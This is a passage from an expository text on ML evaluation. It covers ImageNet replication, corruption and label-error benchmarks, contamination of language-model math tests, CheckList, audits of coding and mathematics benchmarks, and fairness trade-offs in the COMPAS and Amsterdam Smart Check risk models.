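The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two ways of gathering pictures, and the third is sampling error. Sampling error can't explain much, because accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures is within about one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

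Telling the first bracket from the second requires results from many models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have inflated their scores most. Their scores should then have fallen furthest on the new test, but they fell least. This counts against the usual form of overfitting but, as the researchers acknowledge, not against a form that inflates all models' scores by the same amount.

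They suggest two reasons why a decade of reuse did so little harm. Researchers mostly ignore a new model unless it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test pictures from the scores. They also trained similar networks in similar ways on the same training pictures, so there were fewer really different models to choose between than there were attempts.

They also offer a simple model of the straight line, meant only as an illustration. Each picture has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. Its accuracy is $\Phi\left((s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making the pictures harder (raising $\mu$) lowers a middling classifier's accuracy more than a very good one's. A rise large enough to take PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2% would take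 AlexNet from 56.5% to about 42%, and AlexNet actually scored 44.0%. So harder pictures alone would give a slope above 1. This fits the explanation that the pictures were harder, but it also makes the slope weaker evidence against overfitting, because the effect of harder pictures could mask a little overfitting by the newer models.

The most direct evidence comes from two more test sets, which Recht and colleagues selected using different rules from the same pool of Flickr pictures. Workers had judged every picture, and the researchers removed the mislabelled ones by hand.

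| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, including the pictures that were hardest for the models.

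### How noise let in the harder pictures

The old ImageNet test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in these measurements, and its matched replacement had 0.73, so the replacement should have been slightly easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was not.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often all workers would tick a picture. If 60% of all workers would tick it, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight out of ten will. The raw Flickr pool held many such middling pictures, but ImageNet's makers had already screened most of them out of the original. So when a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both score 0.8, the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be too high by chance, and its true frequency is probably lower. Matching pictures by these noisy scores therefore tends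 to make the new test's pictures less clear than the ImageNet pictures they were matched to.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $n$ workers per picture, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the matched set has the intended frequencies, and the rest looks like the unscreened pool. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, ten workers leave 29% of the pictures effectively unscreened, and 40 workers leave 9%.

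They then had 40 workers judge each picture. The old set now averaged 85.2% and the new one 80.7%, so the new set, previously two points higher, was now more than four points lower. Reweighting the new pictures to match the old set on these better measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two statistical corrections for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 and then to 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the better models no longer showed a clear extra gain.

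This second experiment paid workers more and screened them for reliability, which probably explains why both averages rose. But the workers couldn't tell old pictures from new, and the bias also appears in the original data. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers per picture, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from differences in the pictures, or from noise that the corrections miss, since some workers tick more freely than others.

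In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that a primary cause of the drop is that many photographs have more than one valid label. A desk with a keyboard on it, for example, shows two things that each have their own ImageNet class, but the benchmark accepts only one label. The researchers rescored 315 models to allow for the extra labels. If a picture had three valid labels, they compared the model's top three guesses with all three. This substantially reduced the gap between the old and new tests.

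That may be too strong. They cite an earlier estimate, based on 1,000 pictures from each set, that 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones have more than one valid label. If models did equally well on each type of picture in both sets, this difference could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. But the samples are small, and the new pictures may differ in other ways, such as having more labels each. The explanation may also overlap with the one about noise, if workers are less likely to tick a cluttered picture.

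Counting every valid label as correct also changes how models compare with people. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), the best human labeller scored 97.4% on this measure, and two of the best models of the time scored higher. People still did slightly better on objects.

### Damaged pictures

Finding new photographs and paying people to label them is slow. It is cheaper to damage the old ones, because a slightly foggy picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog and keeps its label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of damage:

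- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

The test set applies 15 kinds of damage to every picture, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions of each picture. The rules discourage developers from training on these kinds of damage, because the aim is to test how a model performs on something new, but allow training on anything else.

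Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different kinds of damage are hard to compare. The researchers therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on damage of kind $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

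The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean pictures from its error rate at each severity, so it compares how much the corruption raises their error rates. Suppose a classifier makes 24% errors on clean pictures and 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75% at the five severities of fog, while AlexNet makes 44% on clean pictures and 52, 60, 68, 76 and 84% in fog. The corruption error is 275/340, or 81%, because the new classifier makes fewer errors than AlexNet in fog. The relative corruption error is (275 − 120)/(340 − 220), or 129%, because fog raises the new classifier's error rate more than AlexNet's.

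In a similar case with real networks, ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean pictures and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors. On damaged pictures, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative score of 105%. Several years of progress had produced more accurate networks that were no better at withstanding damage. Other designs did improve. DenseNet-121 was slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean pictures, with 25.6% errors, but had an mCE of 73.4% and a relative score of 92.8%. An evaluator who used the ordinary ImageNet score to choose between the two for an outdoor camera would pick the wrong one.

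She shouldn't rely on the mCE either. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy with each kind of damage weighted by how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 kinds equally, even though a camera in the tropics will never be exposed to frost. A program also generates the damage, whereas real snow changes what is in a scene as well as how clearly it shows up in the image.

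A companion test, ImageNet-P, changes a picture in tiny steps and counts how often the model's answer changes. When pictures were gradually rescaled, ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. The test needs no labels, because an answer that changes between two nearly identical pictures is a fault whatever the pictures show.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The other tests on ImageNet pictures inherit any mistakes in the labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a program to narrow the search.

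The program uses a trained model's probabilities for each item to estimate how often items of one class carry the label of another. Tigers, for instance, are more likely to be mislabelled as cheetahs than as CD players. From this it estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many items, starting with those where the model's probabilities most strongly favour a different label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged item and said whether it matched the given label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

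Workers confirmed about half of the flags on average. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 pictures and workers confirmed 2,916, or nearly 6% of the set. The true figure is probably much higher, because experts who spent over a minute per picture, compared with about five seconds for the workers, also found problems in 16% of the pictures that the program had not flagged. That brings the total to around 20%, though in more than half of the unflagged pictures with problems, the problem was that a second label was also valid.

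Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. But Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the models on just the pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. On those pictures, NASNet fell from first with the old labels to 29th with the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. If so, a company whose own data contain many errors could pick the wrong model. In their simulation, the small ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once about 9% of the test pictures had originally been mislabelled, compared with 2.9% in the ImageNet set they used.

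The method itself causes part of this reversal. When a picture's label has changed, a model can't match both the old label and the new one, so a model that does very well on the old labels has to do badly on the new ones. ResNet-50 also supplied the predictions for the ImageNet search, and a picture counted as correctable only if workers preferred the label suggested by that search. This gives ResNet-50, and probably the smaller model in its family, an advantage. The error counts don't have this problem, since people checked them and experts reviewed a sample of the pictures that the program had passed.

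### New arithmetic problems for language models

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Developers soon cited scores on it as evidence that their language models could reason. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues, many of them at the data company Scale AI, created a comparable set, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote its roughly 1,200 problems without help from language models. The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps in the solutions, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people get right. They kept the new problems private so that nobody could train models on them.

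The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the revised one. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. On ImageNet, all the models had fallen by similar amounts, which suggested that the new pictures were harder. Harder problems can't fully explain the drops here, because some families' scores barely changed.

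To look for memorisation, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old GSM8K problems, which tends to be higher if the model saw that text in training. Models that assigned it a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, and the relationship accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' ranks. Other causes may also have contributed. For example, a developer might have trained a model on exercises written in the style of GSM8K, which would raise its GSM8K score without any copying. Even the models whose scores dropped most solved many of the new problems, which they could not have seen in training.

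These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, accepts that language models' scores on old and fresh tests are still correlated, as with GSM8K and GSM1k, but argues that this correlation suits a benchmark better than an evaluation. A stale test may be good enough for comparing models, but not for a buyer who needs to know how often one model will be wrong.

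### Detecting contamination

The ImageNet researchers could assume that the models had never trained on the test pictures, but that assumption is hard to defend for language models. Developers train them on text from all over the web, and Talwar points out that a developer can carefully remove a benchmark and still train on the websites its questions came from. Test questions can also pass from one model to another when a large model writes training text for a smaller one. Many developers don't disclose their training data. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) observe that outsiders then struggle to tell whether a model trained on the test, or to distinguish memory from real ability.

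Anyone who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Benchmark creators can also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. A model that can reproduce the canary was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. But if someone copies only the questions to another site, that copy won't contain the canary.

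An evaluator without the training data can use the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model was trained on them, one of the methods that Dhar and colleagues list. The order in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. The evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for, say, 99 random shuffles. If the published order has the highest probability, the chance of that happening by luck was one in 100. The evaluator needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The test also won't detect training on the questions separately or in other words, so a negative result doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on them.

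Talwar considers the worst case for an evaluator, in which the developer has seen every test item. A model might then be right on those items and wrong on everything else, so the score is informative only if the items cover most of what users will ask. Talwar proves that, when the evaluator sees only the answers to the test items, evaluation works if and only if a fairly small set of inputs makes up nearly all of the use. In one collection of 4.2 billion words from the website Reddit, for example, 10,000 different words made up nearly 93% of the text, so a moderate number of words could test a program that reads English aloud. Similarly, a transit company's chatbot has to answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly, and removing that question from the test because it is all over the web would make the test worse. A small set of items can't cover arithmetic problems in this way, because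 a writer can always change the numbers and the story.

The evaluator can learn more if she can ask follow-up questions. For example, she may suspect that a program meant to multiply any number by a fixed constant has memorised the answer for a test input $x$. She picks a random number $r$, asks for the answers to $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second from the first. The result equals the program's answer for $x$ if it really multiplies, but will usually differ if it has only memorised that answer. Most tasks have no such simple rule, but Talwar sees a similarity to tests that shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question. In one study he cites, shuffling significantly reduced performance.

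### Behavioural tests with CheckList

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues had turned small changes like these into a general method for testing language software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Their tool, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where programmers write many small tests that each check one behaviour. The tester lists the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The examples here are for a program that classifies customers' comments as positive or negative.

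- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. "The food was not good" should come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter. If "Thanks for the smooth flight to Chicago" is positive, it should stay positive with Dallas in place of Chicago. Like the flips in ImageNet-P, this needs no labels.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "I will never fly with you again" to a complaint shouldn't make it more positive.

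Templates generate hundreds of test sentences from each idea. Commercial products from large companies failed many of these tests, including simple ones on negation, and a team that had already tested its own product extensively found new bugs with the tool. Dhar and colleagues list the tool among the responses to doubts about construct validity, since each test is labeled with the ability it is meant to measure. The failure rates don't show how often a program fails in ordinary use. A program that fails 60% of the negation tests may still get most real comments right, because the test sentences don't come from what customers write.

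### Correcting two benchmarks in 2026

Programming benchmarks can contain errors similar to label errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model gets the code and a description of a problem and has to change the code. Automatic tests serve as the ground truth and determine whether the change succeeded. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

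The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and does not measure flaws in the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict but unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Correcting only the overly strict tests can raise scores but not lower them. OpenAI also sells models that compete on this benchmark, so its audit is not independent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

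Epoch AI had corrected its own benchmark, FrontierMath, in June. The benchmark consists of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in a group called Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. If only half of those errors had changed the correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 79% on the old version. Nobody noticed such a limit while scores were low. In July 2025, the best score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems was about 5%.

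By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication. With so few problems, a single wrong answer in the key would have changed the score by more than two points. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

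## The COMPAS risk score and the choice of fairness measure

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It belongs to Northpointe, an American company now called equivant. An inspector can check whether a turbine blade is cracked by looking at a photograph, but COMPAS's predictions can be checked only after enough time has passed. A judge who jails a defendant because of the prediction may also prevent the crime that would have proved it right. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared COMPAS risk scores with two years of criminal records and concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and both sides supported their claims with figures from the same county.

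### How courts used the score

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to give a score from 1 to 10. The questions listed in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, labels scores as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The score compares the defendant with a reference group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe disclosed some of the factors in its formula, such as education and employment, but not the calculation itself.

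Broward County, Florida, mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere used them at sentencing. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley describes one such case in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The scores came with a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

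Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. His expert witness pointed out that the judge did not know whether the reference group came from Wisconsin. The state Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as one factor in decisions such as whether an offender can safely live under supervision, but not to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow this rule, saying that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

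### ProPublica's test in Broward County

Independent evidence on such tools was scarce. A 2013 review of 19 of them found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often by the tool's own developers. ProPublica had no copy of COMPAS and could not run its own cases through it, whereas the Gender Shades auditors could submit their own photographs to the systems they tested. But Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

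ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters limited their data to the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, then matched them by name and date of birth against about 80,000 downloaded criminal records. Misspelled names and wrong dates caused some false matches. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% were wrong, give or take 1.8 percentage points.

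The reporters counted defendants as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new crime within two years of the score, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because the guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The counts for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two-year results were as follows:

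| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |

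Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

Criminal history explains part of the difference but apparently not all of it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The adjustment assumes a simple relationship between age and the odds of a high score, and if that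 assumption fits the data poorly, the 1.7 figure could include some of the effect of age.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe looked at the positive predictive value, the share of people with medium or high scores who go on to reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so these scores indicated about the same risk for both groups. Researchers call this predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration between groups, which requires each of the ten scores to correspond to the same rate of reoffending regardless of race. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly passed both tests on ProPublica's data.

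A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same risk for every group, because she sees the score and doesn't know what the defendant will do. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for defendants of one race and a 40% risk for those of another, she would have to take race into account to read it correctly. In Broward County, COMPAS scores had this problem with men and women. About 61% of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women it rated high risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

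### Why both sets of figures could be right

Chouldechova showed that if a tool has predictive parity and the groups reoffend at different rates, the error rates have to differ somewhere. The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people. Then *Np* people reoffend and the tool flags *Np*(1−FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. These are the true positives. The other *N*(1−*p*) people do not reoffend, and the tool flags *N*(1−*p*)FPR of them, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. That gives

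$$N(1-p)\,FPR = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\,Np\,(1-FNR)$$

and dividing both sides by *N*(1−*p*) gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. If half of the first group reoffends, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, the first factor, the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, drops to 0.667 and the false positive rate is about 29%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the tool's predictive value and miss rate are the same in both. Changing the threshold can't remove this conflict as long as predictive parity holds, some flags are wrong, and the tool catches some reoffenders.

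*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold. It concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated probabilities within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

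A short argument shows why. Let *x* be the average score of those who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = (1−*p*)*x* + *py*. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be the same too, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions without being any good, for example by giving everyone the same score, like the crack detector that scored every blade 0.10. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign.

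### What the mathematics leaves open

Someone still has to choose which condition to give up. Chouldechova calculates the effects of some of the choices in Broward County. If the tool kept the predictive value for Black defendants at the white level and also lowered their false positive rate to the white level, their false negative rate would rise to about 70%, so the tool would miss most Black reoffenders. A court could instead equalise both error rates and let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be better in some cases. Its drawback is that the court would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

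The right fairness measure depends on what a high score leads to. Suppose it adds 12 months to a sentence. With the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Among those who would have reoffended, the difference is about 2.4 months. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the same error rates mean that white defendants who need help are more likely to miss it. The report in the Loomis case described targeting this kind of help as a proper use of the scores. A possible victim may care most about the misses, people who score low but reoffend. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, a range wide enough to justify very different thresholds.

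Both sides also used arrest records to determine who had reoffended, though courts care about crimes whether or not they lead to an arrest. In 2015 American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the records can make an even-handed tool look biased. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and the tool flags 65% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in both. Its true predictive value is then 68% in both groups, and its true false positive rate is 30%. But if police arrest 80% of reoffenders in group A and only 60% in group B, an evaluator using arrest records would measure a predictive value of 55% for A and 41% for B, and false positive rates of 36% and 40%. Arrests of innocent people, who are then wrongly counted as reoffenders, add errors in the other direction.

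ProPublica's sample contained too many reoffenders. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica defended its analysis by saying that it included only people with two years of data, to make the comparison like-for-like. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which people received their scores and found that this was true only of those who had not reoffended. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of data. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. The 998 extra reoffenders raised the sample's overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

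Removing these people leaves the false positive rates unchanged and barely affects the false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The predictive values change, however, because they depend on the base rate. If the overall false negative rate stays at 37%, the positive predictive value falls from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half the people with medium or high scores did not reoffend within two years. By the time Barenstein found the error, the dataset had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and many researchers had tested new methods on it without checking how ProPublica had built it.

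### Untrained people and a two-factor model

COMPAS was not very accurate. It was right about 65% of the time on ProPublica's sample. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time on that sample and 64% of the time on Barenstein's corrected sample, although it would have identified no reoffenders.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward data. Participants' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend were right 62% of the time on average. Dressel and Farid also reported that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

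In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid called inputs assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. It also said that the study lacked an independent sample to validate its results. The correction about the inputs weakens the contrast between a two-factor formula and a 137-factor one, but it does not change how accurate COMPAS is.

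Another reply, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement.

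### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Courts had used COMPAS for years before ProPublica tested it, but Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, before relying on it. City caseworkers read each benefit application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators, be right about a larger share of them, and avoid bias.

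The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the system, the city admitted that deciding which of these cases had merited investigation was partly subjective. More than half were labelled as meriting it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

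The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
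| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch applicants, so Chouldechova's identity applies. The gap also looks smaller on the city's measure than on the false positive rate, because a group in which more people merit investigation has fewer people who can be wrongly flagged.

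To reduce the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave people with a Western nationality more weight among cases that had merited investigation and less among cases that had not, and did the opposite for everyone else. On the test data, the gap in the city's measure nearly closed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. When base rates differ, the theorems rule out equality on all the measures together, but a poor model can still improve on several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling this trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

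Caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In the city's own tests, the new model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about Smart Check, accordingly says that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. It still said this in September 2025, two years after the city had stopped using the model.

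In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It increased the number of people sent to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others and women 22% more often than men. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 and another €35,000 on consultants.

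Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, who merited investigation less often than the people in the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not obviously have undone the reversal. Nobody has explained the reversal, though some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. With rates of 25% and 30.5%, it would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

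The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. Without caseworkers' decisions on the same applications, no one can tell from the pilot whether the model was worse or the applicants were different.

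The reporters had far more access than ProPublica did. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model, so they could score invented applicants. Privacy law barred them from seeing real applicants' records, but the city ran their tests on those records and gave them counts for eight ways of grouping the applicants, at each stage of the project, before and after the reweighting. The reporters found from these counts that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than non-parents, which the city had not checked, and that the reweighting had made this worse.

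They had to trust the city's counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The counts also covered only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. Testing for this kind of discrimination requires the individual records or a new set of counts.

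### Decisions and other outputs from language models

To calculate these error rates, an evaluator needs a yes-or-no answer about each person and an outcome that shows whether the answer was right. If a language model marks each benefit application "investigate" or "do not investigate", the evaluator can compare those answers with the results of a thorough check of the applications, including those marked "do not investigate". The evaluator could then fill in the Amsterdam table for the model.

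If the same model writes a letter explaining the rules to an applicant, there are no wrong or missed flags to count. The evaluator can change the applicant's name and see whether the advice changes, much as researchers do with paired job applications, but a difference would not show which letter gave better advice. If a model summarises applications for a caseworker, the evaluator can count the caseworker's wrong decisions, but the error rate depends on both the caseworker and the model. To measure the model's effect, the evaluator would also need decisions on comparable applications that caseworkers had read without a summary.

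## A hospital sepsis alert and medical chatbots tested in use

External validation means testing a prediction model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Hospitals differ in whom they treat, which tests they order and how they record a diagnosis, so a model can do well on held-back records from its original hospital and badly elsewhere. This is an example of distribution shift, which also worried the people who rebuilt ImageNet.

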